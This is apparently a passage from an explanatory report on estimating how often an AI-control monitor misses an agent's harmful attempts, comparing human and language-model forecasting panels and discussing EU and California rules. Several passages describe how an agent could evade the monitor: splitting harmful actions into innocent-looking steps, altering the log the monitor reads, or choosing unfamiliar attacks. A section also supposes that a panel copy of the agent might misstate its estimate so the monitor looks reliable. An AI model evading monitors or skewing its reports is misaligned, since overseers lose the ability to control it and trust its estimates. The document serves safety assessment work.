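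Future studies could get both kinds of evidence from tests that companies already run. Before a red team starts work, the organizers could ask a panel how many hours it will need to defeat a filter, and what share of the attacks that beat the filter will also get past a second check. The answers would arrive within weeks and show which experts understand how safeguards fail. These seed questions would also be much closer to the invented company's target question than questions about next month's false alarms. Experts would still have to judge how an AI agent differs from a team of human testers, but the organizers would know which experts had correctly predicted the testers' results.

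## Can language models replace the expert panel?

Barrett and colleagues used a Delphi panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, to quantify doubts about a safety case, such as whether a developer would shut down its own system. Each copy received the question and one of 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or policy analyst, and replied with a probability. A program then sent every copy a summary of the answers, and the copies answered again. The process ended after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure was a weighted average that favored copies whose answers varied least between rounds. This weighting is questionable because it penalizes a copy for correcting an early mistake.

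Barrett and colleagues first tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, even though the humans sometimes had six more months of news. But the panel tended to give less extreme probabilities than the humans, so its better calibration may come more from caution than from knowledge.

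The panel then judged eight doubts about the safety case. It gave seven of them between 62% and 73%, and gave 19% to the eighth, that models would scheme to get around fine-tuning. The results varied little across ten repeat runs, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points. The method is therefore repeatable, but this does not show that it is accurate. The seven figures are also so similar that the panel probably could not tell those doubts apart.

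### Tests that a reliable panel must pass

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested a more elaborate panel. Five copies of a model play roles such as malware analyst and compliance officer, and each gives an estimate, a range and written reasons. Another copy acts as mediator and summarizes the main arguments for higher and lower figures without naming the panelists. The panelists then revise their estimates, and a formula pools them.

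Nobody can check such a panel's answer to a question like the company's, so Lorenz and Fritz look for tests that any reliable estimator would pass. The panel should be accurate and well calibrated on similar questions with known answers. Its estimates should also move in the right direction when it receives relevant evidence, and get worse when it loses that evidence. Passing both tests doesn't prove that the panel is right about the target question. Lorenz and Fritz count agreement with human experts only as supporting evidence, since the humans may be wrong.

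The questions with known answers came from three benchmarks that measure how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks. For each question, the panel saw all the results except one, along with descriptions of the agents, and was asked to estimate the missing success rate.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1: correlation, average error | Claude Opus 4.1: correlation, average error | Error from guessing the average |
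|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97, 5.7 points | 0.95, 6.1 points | 12.3 points |
| Cybench | 0.97, 4.5 points | 0.98, 4.9 points | 20.0 points |
| CyberGym | 0.91, 5.6 points | 0.93, 4.9 points | 16.7 points |

Memorization doesn't explain much of this. Cybench is the only one of the three benchmarks that came out before the models' training data ended, and when Lorenz and Fritz asked the models to recall its results without any context, the average errors were 18.9 and 13.4 points. The BountyBench correlations are less impressive than they look, though, because agents fix flaws far more often than they find them. Simply predicting the average for each type of task would give a correlation of 0.79. The benchmark test also used a single round of estimates, so it didn't test whether the mediator and the revisions help.

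When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation fell from 0.97 to −0.22 on Cybench and from 0.92 to −0.40 on CyberGym. The negative figures are partly an artifact, because guessing the average score of the other agents produces a correlation of −1: that average is slightly lower when the withheld score is high. But the panel clearly predicted poorly without the names. Describing the benchmark barely helped, and nearly all the improvement came from naming the agents.

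The panel therefore passed the evidence test, but the invented company should be concerned that one panelist relied on GPT-4o's reputation, estimating its success rate by placing it between stronger and weaker models. The company's monitor has no public reputation, so asking a panel about it would be more like the anonymous condition, unless the company could supply equally useful information.

### Errors larger than the answer

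An average error of five percentage points is tolerable for an agent that succeeds 40% of the time, but it is as large as the company's entire 5% limit for the miss probability. Errors may be smaller near zero, but these benchmarks are poorly suited to testing that. Each BountyBench and Cybench figure comes from 40 tasks, so the lowest possible success rate above zero is 2.5%. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, enough to show that the two panels' calibration was off by 2.2 to 2.6 points, more than chance would explain. An error of that size is small for ordinary success rates but more than four times a miss probability of 0.5%.

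The panelists' ranges were also too narrow to rely on. Depending on the benchmark, they contained the true value 39% to 80% of the time, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating them as calibrated intervals.

### Agreement with human experts

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three human studies, including the malware workshop in which two groups of cybersecurity experts had settled on different views. Across the five tasks, those groups differed by 16.6 points on average. The GPT-5.1 panel came within 5.0 points of the more worried group, and the Opus panel within 12.8. Because the two groups disagreed so much, a model panel could agree closely with one of them and still be wrong. The models also received the same 25% baseline as the humans, so they may have anchored on it in the same way.

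The human experts understood one puzzle, called Unbreakable, better than the models did. They had noticed that it was easier than its long solving time suggested, while the models may have treated that time as an accurate measure of difficulty. The models put the criminals' chance of success at 51% to 61%, and the humans put it at 30% to 39%.

In the second study, on ransomware, the model panels came close to the human medians on probabilities but not on counts. The panels estimated how many criminal groups there would be with the most capable AI, starting from a baseline of 10. The human median was 30, GPT-5.1's was 27 and Opus's was 175.

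Most panelists misread one question about ransomware. The briefing gave the average ransom among victims who pay, $550,000, and the share of victims who pay, 30%. The researchers wanted panelists to update the first figure, but four of the five panelists on each model started from the product of the two, $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the wording, every panelist's first estimate for the least capable AI was within 6% of $550,000.

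Before that correction, discussion had made the Opus panel worse. The one panelist that had read the question correctly cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000, explaining that the first figure was "an outlier on the high side". Lorenz and Fritz found the others' misreading only in the models' longer reasoning traces, not in the panel's written reasons. An analyst therefore can't assume that a sensible explanation describes how a model reached its number. GPT-5.1's explanations were about three times as long as the human experts', but *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns against treating the length of a rationale as evidence of quality.

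The third study was the 2019 elicitation on melting ice sheets. For 2050 under strong warming, both model panels gave medians of about 65 millimeters of sea-level rise, roughly half the human experts' figure of 120, although the models could have read the published study. Lorenz and Fritz then gave GPT-5.1 a few years of newer observations, and its medians fell by 11% to 28%, including those for 2300. Their evidence test can show that a panel responds to new information, but not that it responds by the right amount, and they don't claim that it did here.

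### Many roles, one model

Giving panelists different roles adds little variety. In the ransomware study, panelists with different roles on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round, while panelists with the same role on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the difference between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between models shrank only to 4.4.

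If every pair of panelists has errors with correlation *ρ*, averaging *n* of them reduces random error only as much as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent panelists. With an invented correlation of 0.8, five panelists are worth 1.19 independent ones, and 50 are worth 1.24. Suppose the company asks five copies of a model about its monitor and they all answer between 3% and 5%. This looks more reassuring than its human experts' answers of 2%, 20% and 0.5%, but the copies may agree only because none of them thought of expert B's attack. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread of the first round and the disagreement between base models, instead of by the panel's final spread.

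Small changes in wording can also move a model's estimate. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models short descriptions of everyday scenes and measured how far one new sentence changed their probabilities. In 13 of 15 model setups, the change was 2.0 to 8.9 points smaller when "someone said that" introduced the sentence than when the prompt presented it as something the model had learned. Some discount for hearsay is reasonable, but in several setups the hearsay wording also made models more likely to move in the wrong direction. A company that writes "testers reported" in one briefing and "tests found" in another might get different estimates for reasons unrelated to its monitors.

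Jhang also found that models asked for a single probability often answered at the ends of the scale. Asking for five weighted estimates made such answers less common in all 15 setups. This could prevent a careless answer of zero, but nobody has shown that it makes small probabilities more accurate.

### How well do models forecast?

Models have improved quickly at forecasting events that people can later check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the same limitation and planned to collect new human forecasts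 in fall 2026.

A contest with current human forecasts gave a similar result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was about 20 points. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so a company can't make a good panel just by adding more models.

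These contests provide little evidence about very small probabilities. ForecastBench reports a rescaled Brier score, which barely distinguishes a forecast of 0.1% from one of 1%. Small models can overestimate even moderately unlikely events. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, gave two small models 500 questions on which 15% of the answers were yes. The models' average forecast was at least 33% in every setup, and every setup scored worse than a constant forecast of 15%. One model's average rose from 33% to 49% when it could read news articles. A long briefing about possible attacks might inflate a model's estimate in the same way.

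More capable models have a different problem with extreme outcomes. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, showed models the early, exponential phase of simulated epidemics that later collapsed. The more capable models made worse forecasts because they raised the top of their ranges to follow the growth. When growth was linear before the drop, the more capable models did better. In a related test on a strategy game, the more capable models had better Brier scores on yes-or-no questions even though their full distributions were worse. A company that chose its panelists from a leaderboard of yes-or-no forecasts could miss this weakness.

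### Leaked and copied answers

Researchers often test models on past events to avoid waiting for results, but this can give away the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question from 2021 on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A model that knows it is taking the test in 2025 can work out that the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and a yes could not have been confirmed yet. In one published test set, at least 10% of the questions were trivial to answer with this kind of reasoning.

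Search engines also leak answers. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and excluded everything after 2018, the results still featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic. They also warn that developers' announced training cutoffs don't guarantee that a model has seen no later data.

Asking about future events solves these problems, but models can still copy human forecasts. *The copier line* reports that by August 2026, 442 ForecastBench entrants would have done better by repeating the market price they received with the question, and the company has no such price to give its panel.

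### AI systems rating safeguards on AI systems

Jackson and colleagues say that using language models to estimate AI risk may be circular, because the models have the same kind of architecture as the systems being assessed. They also point out that a model's estimates reflect its training data, which may be biased or manipulated.

The simplest danger for the company is that the monitor and the panel share a blind spot. If the monitor can't detect a harmful action that the agent has split into innocent-looking steps, a panelist running on the same model may not identify that attack either. The panel would then leave out the cases the monitor misses. Using another developer's model should reduce this danger but, as with layered monitors, might not remove it.

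A more speculative danger is that a model might bias its estimates on purpose. Jackson and colleagues worry that more capable systems could do this, since they may know when someone is evaluating them. If the agent wanted to cause harm, a copy of it on the panel would have a reason to call the monitor reliable. Good results on seed questions wouldn't rule this out, because the copy could answer those honestly and misstate only the target question. The company should at least keep the agent's own model off the panel.

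### What a model panel can add

The best reason to use a model panel is that the company can question it repeatedly. Lorenz and Fritz's rerun of the malware workshop with GPT-5.1 cost $1.69 and took five minutes. The company could ask fresh copies for the miss probability as a percentage, as "1 in X" and as a number of attacks caught, then see how far the answers differ. Human experts would remember their earlier answers. If the models misread a question, as they did with the ransom, the company could fix the wording before any specialist saw it.

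Models could also answer the thousands of seed questions needed to check very small probabilities, which no human panel would do. But it would be hard to find that many independent questions whose answers the model has never seen. Even a good result would be based on recorded failures rather than on an attack that nobody has tried.

Barrett and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of panel by showing the models' forecasts and reasons to human experts. The company should do this only after its experts have given their first estimates privately. Jackson and colleagues expect policymakers to be more skeptical of estimates from models alone, which is another reason to keep people involved. The models' reasons may be more useful than their numbers. If a model describes an attack that A, B and C all overlooked, the engineers can stage it and see whether the monitor catches it.

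## Should the answer be a single probability?

The invented company's experts estimated the monitor's miss probability at 2%, 20% and 0.5%. The pooled figure ranged from 2% to 11%, depending on how the company weighted the estimates. The company could put one of these figures in its safety case, report a range, or refuse to give a number.

### The case against a number

In the 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against giving a probability, at least when governments would act on it. They discuss estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction, which differ by a factor of 100 or more even within one forecasting tournament.

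Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways for a forecaster to persuade a skeptic. An insurer can point to a reference class, a set of similar past cases such as the accidents of drivers in the same city. Astronomers, who have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, can also use theory about how impacts become rarer with size to estimate the chance of one larger than any on record. A forecaster with neither a reference class nor a theory can still point to a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor think that nobody who forecasts human extinction from AI has any of the three.

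They illustrate the problem with track records by imagining two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, while the other never reports less than 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it takes about a hundred million forecasts for the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better on the logarithmic score, and about a trillion on the Brier score.

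These figures are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, most of them about ordinary events, where luck affects the scores far more than the difference in skill does. If they answered the same questions, their scores on the ordinary ones would cancel out. By a rough calculation, 100,000 to 200,000 questions would then be enough under the logarithmic score, or 1,000 to 2,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. No panel will answer that many either, but the problem is less hopeless than it appears in the essay.

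Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a guess does not provide one. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers.

### How much of this applies to a safety layer

An expert who estimates a miss probability has more to work with than one who forecasts extinction. The company's 300 staged attempts are a reference class for real attempts that resemble them, and the company can score its experts on miss rates measured in past tests. The baseline is also clearer, because without the monitor nothing would flag the agent's actions. A reader of the essay objects that nobody can say what AI risk would be without any mitigation, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development.

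But the reference class covers only part of the question. In the earlier arithmetic, 80% of real attempts resembled the staged ones, and the monitor missed 1% of those. The other 20% contributed ten of the 10.8 percentage points in the overall miss rate. For these attempts, the company has no close reference class and no good theory of what the agent would try, so the objection almost fully applies.

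Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate extinction risk, because people who want to restrict AI rely on high estimates and should have to defend them. A company that wants to deploy an agent relies on a low estimate, so by the same principle it has the burden of proving that its 2% is not too low.

### What happens without a number

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to state a probability still act on one. Suppose the agent earns the company $1 million a year, an unflagged attack would cost $100 million, and there is a 10% chance of an attempt each year. The expected annual loss is $10 million times the miss probability, so deployment pays only if that probability is below 10%. A manager who calls the miss probability unknowable and approves the deployment has acted as if it were below 10%. Nobody can challenge that assumption before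 the decision or score it afterwards, because the manager never stated it. Touzet and colleagues similarly argue that in risk analysis, scenarios without estimates cannot support real trade-offs.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving a probability to a unique event. They object to governments relying on unjustified probabilities, and recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. Another reader replies that uncertainty also means the risk could be high, so the policies should make sense in that case too.

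Some of the company's choices pass both tests. For example, disconnecting one copy of the backups costs little and is worth doing whether the monitor misses 1% of attempts or 40%. But deployment is profitable if the monitor misses 2% of attempts and loses money if it misses 20%, so the company has to estimate the miss probability to make that decision, although it may not need an exact figure.

### Separating ignorance from chance

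In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes keeping probability but also asking how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The two answers need not add up to 100%, and whatever is left over represents ignorance.

Lohn explains this with a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the person's "belief" in rolling a star, meaning how far the evidence supports it, is 1/6. At most four sides could have stars, so the "plausibility" of a star is 4/6. If the person assumes that the hidden sides have stars as often as the ones they have seen, the probability is 1/3.

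The method comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, which the statistician Glenn Shafer set out in a 1976 book. In a standard example, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses a man of murder. The jury has 80% belief in his guilt but not 20% belief in his innocence, because an unreliable witness may still have named the right man.

A single probability hides this difference. Lohn represents an expert's view as three numbers: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. He calculates the probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two. Both (0.25, 0.75, 0) and (0.001, 0.003, 0.996) therefore give 25%, though the first expert claims to know everything relevant and the second almost nothing. Two groups' probabilities of extinction could even differ by a factor of 250 when their first numbers are the same and they disagree only about how strong the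 evidence against extinction is.

The same method works for the monitor. The company treats the 80% of attempts that resemble its tests like the visible sides of the die, and the other 20% like the hidden ones:

| | Die shows a star | Monitor misses the next attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that it will happen (belief) | 1/6 | 0.8% |
| Evidence that it won't | 2/6 | 79.2% |
| Ignorance | 3/6 | 20% |
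| Plausibility | 4/6 | 20.8% |

The company can now say that the miss probability is between 0.8% and 20.8%, and that nearly all of the gap comes from unfamiliar attempts. It should not use Lohn's formula to turn this range into a single probability. The formula gives 1% because it assumes that the monitor would do as well on unfamiliar attempts as on staged ones. That assumption is unsafe when an agent chooses its attempts to avoid the monitor. Splitting the ignorance evenly between catching and missing gives 10.8%, as before, but the evidence does not require either choice.

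The bounds also depend on a judgment, the 80%. If only 60% of real attempts resemble the staged ones, plausibility rises to 40.6%.

### What wide bounds cost

The range from 0.8% to 20.8% includes values on both sides of the company's 5% limit for deployment. To bring the top of the range below 5% without learning anything about unfamiliar attempts, the company would have to show that about 96% of real attempts resemble its tests, which it probably could not do.

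A second layer may not help either. If the company has the same bounds for the cutoff and doesn't know how the two layers' failures are related, the chance that both fail could be as high as 20.8%, the same as with one layer. If it could show that they fail independently, the upper bound would be 4.3%. Using bounds makes it clear how much the benefit of several layers depends on independence, but it also means the company can't take credit for a layer that probably does some good.

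Combining the experts' estimates is harder still. Dempster's rule, one of the methods Lohn describes, multiplies the experts' figures and discards the cases in which they contradict each other. If the company uses A's 2% and B's 20% with no weight set aside for ignorance, the experts agree on a miss with weight 2% × 20% = 0.4% and on a catch with weight 98% × 80% = 78.4%. The combined miss probability is 0.4 / (0.4 + 78.4), or about 0.5%, which is lower than either expert's estimate. Adding C's 0.5% lowers it to about one in 39,000. The probability falls because the rule treats each expert's estimate as separate evidence that the monitor works, although all three have mostly studied the same tests.

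A variant called Yager's rule assigns the contradictions to ignorance and gives a range of 0.4% to 21.6% for A and B. For experts who have read the same evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling. When there is no ignorance, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of odds, which gave 2.9% for all three experts. Lohn acknowledges that having several rules with strange and varied results is an important shortcoming.

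Belief and plausibility are also harder to check than probabilities. An expert could avoid ever being wrong by always answering "between 0 and 100%", which would tell the company nothing. Lohn concedes that analysts have had more practice with probabilities and that belief and plausibility estimates may turn out less accurate. His main aim is to describe and communicate risk better, so the two extra questions may be worth asking even if the company does no calculations with the answers. If B says "I have strong evidence that splitting an action works against similar monitors" and C says "I can't think of a way past it", the company learns more than it would from their estimates of 20% and 0.5% alone.

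### Ranking safeguards and choosing tests

How good an estimate has to be depends on what the company will do with it. Jackson and colleagues write that a rough or one-sided estimate may be adequate for deciding which safeguards to prioritize, while enforcing a risk limit may require conservative assumptions and upper bounds. They point out that two risk models can give very different estimates of yearly damage and still rank safeguards in the same order.

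Say the experts estimate that monitor X misses 2% of attempts and monitor Y misses 6%. If both figures are five times too low, the true rates are 10% and 30%. The company was still right to prefer X, but X's miss rate is twice the limit. The ranking is still correct because the same error affected both estimates. If only X's estimate were five times too low, the ranking would be wrong. This could happen if the agent can alter the log that X reads and Y doesn't use that log. Before trusting a ranking, the company should ask what could be wrong with one estimate and not the other.

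Rough numbers are also good enough for choosing the next test. The staged miss rate contributes less than one percentage point to the total, and unfamiliar attempts could contribute up to 20 points, so the company should test unfamiliar attempts next. This holds whether staged attempts resemble 70% or 90% of real ones. If the choice is wrong, the company has wasted some testers' time.

The estimate can also help determine how many attacks to try. To stay within the 5% limit, the monitor can miss at most 21% of unfamiliar attempts, since 0.8% + 20% × 21% = 5%. If separate outside teams devised 13 new kinds of attack and the monitor caught them all, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate for such attacks would be just under 21%. If it missed one, the teams would need 21 attacks in total to get a limit below 21%.

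### Deciding whether a limit is met

Suppose the monitor catches all 13. The total is now at most 4.9%, which is within the limit. But that figure assumes that staged attempts resemble 80% of real ones. If they resemble only 75%, the same results give 5.9%, and the monitor fails. Nobody can judge that share to within five percentage points, so an estimate of it that was easily good enough for choosing a test is too rough for deciding whether the monitor meets the limit.

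An upper bound should replace the best guess when passing a bad layer would do much more harm than rejecting a good one and the uncertainty is large compared with the distance to the limit. Both conditions hold here. The company's weighted estimate was 4.3% after it allowed for related seed questions, but other reasonable assumptions about those questions gave estimates from 2.8% to 6.0%. The company should compare the 6.0% with its limit.

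The mean of an expert's range already allows for uncertainty, and it is the right number for weighing costs against benefits when a company bears all the costs itself. But the mean depends heavily on the highest values in the range, which experts have the least evidence about. A risk limit is also usually a promise to other people, who did not choose the experts and have no reason to accept their best guess.

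Upper bounds can be too cautious as well. If a calculation has five independent inputs and the analyst sets each one at its 95% upper limit, the chance that all five are that high is about 3 in 10 million. A better method is to use realistic ranges for the inputs and take the upper bound of the result. The company should also consider what it will do if it rejects the monitor, because rejecting it makes little sense if the agent will then run without one.

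Some industries avoid part of this problem with fixed rules. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine probability estimates for ordinary risks with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. The company could require that one copy of the backups always be unreachable by the agent, however small the estimated risk. It can enforce this by controlling what the agent is connected to, though it can't give a similar guarantee about what the agent will try.

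### What the law requires

The European Union and California both require developers of the most advanced models to assess severe risks, but neither demands a numerical probability.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice for complying with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The estimate may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, so a rating such as "moderate" is enough, as is a table entry that pairs "unlikely" with "high" impact. Developers must use "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues note that the code doesn't define these and that experts don't agree on what they are.

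Developers must also set measurable risk tiers, which they define by what a model can do. They may include estimates of risk but don't have to. The code leaves more room for numbers about timing. Developers must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, drawing on surveys and pooled forecasts.

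The code tells developers to apply a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, which is the closest it comes to requiring an upper bound. The margin has to allow for the possibility that someone circumvents or switches off safeguards, and for uncertainty in the assessment, for example based on how accurate similar assessments have been. A company could estimate that uncertainty from its experts' record on seed questions. If their 90% ranges contained the truth only 60% of the time, it should widen their ranges for the monitor. But the code doesn't specify how large the margin should be, and a developer that rates its risk "moderate" has no obvious way to add one.

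The AI Act itself is binding. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of their global turnover or €15 million. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month.

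*California SB 53* (2025) covers any "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law does not define how probable a risk must be to count as material. Large developers must publish how they set capability thresholds, review whether their safeguards are adequate, and manage the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of internal use, but they can do all of this in words, without giving numerical probabilities.

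SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A specific figure is easier to prove wrong than "very low", so this rule may give cautious lawyers a reason to leave numbers out.

California's requirements may become stricter. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September the governor ordered new safety rules that revive parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on advanced AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

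Requiring a single probability would probably produce many figures stated confidently on little evidence. It may be more useful to require, as the EU code does, that developers describe the foreseeable conditions under which their argument for accepting a risk would no longer hold. The company could write that its argument fails if outside testers get more than one in five unfamiliar attacks past the monitor, or if anyone finds a way for the agent to alter the log. A regulator could check both conditions, even if the company never stated how likely the monitor is to miss a real attack.
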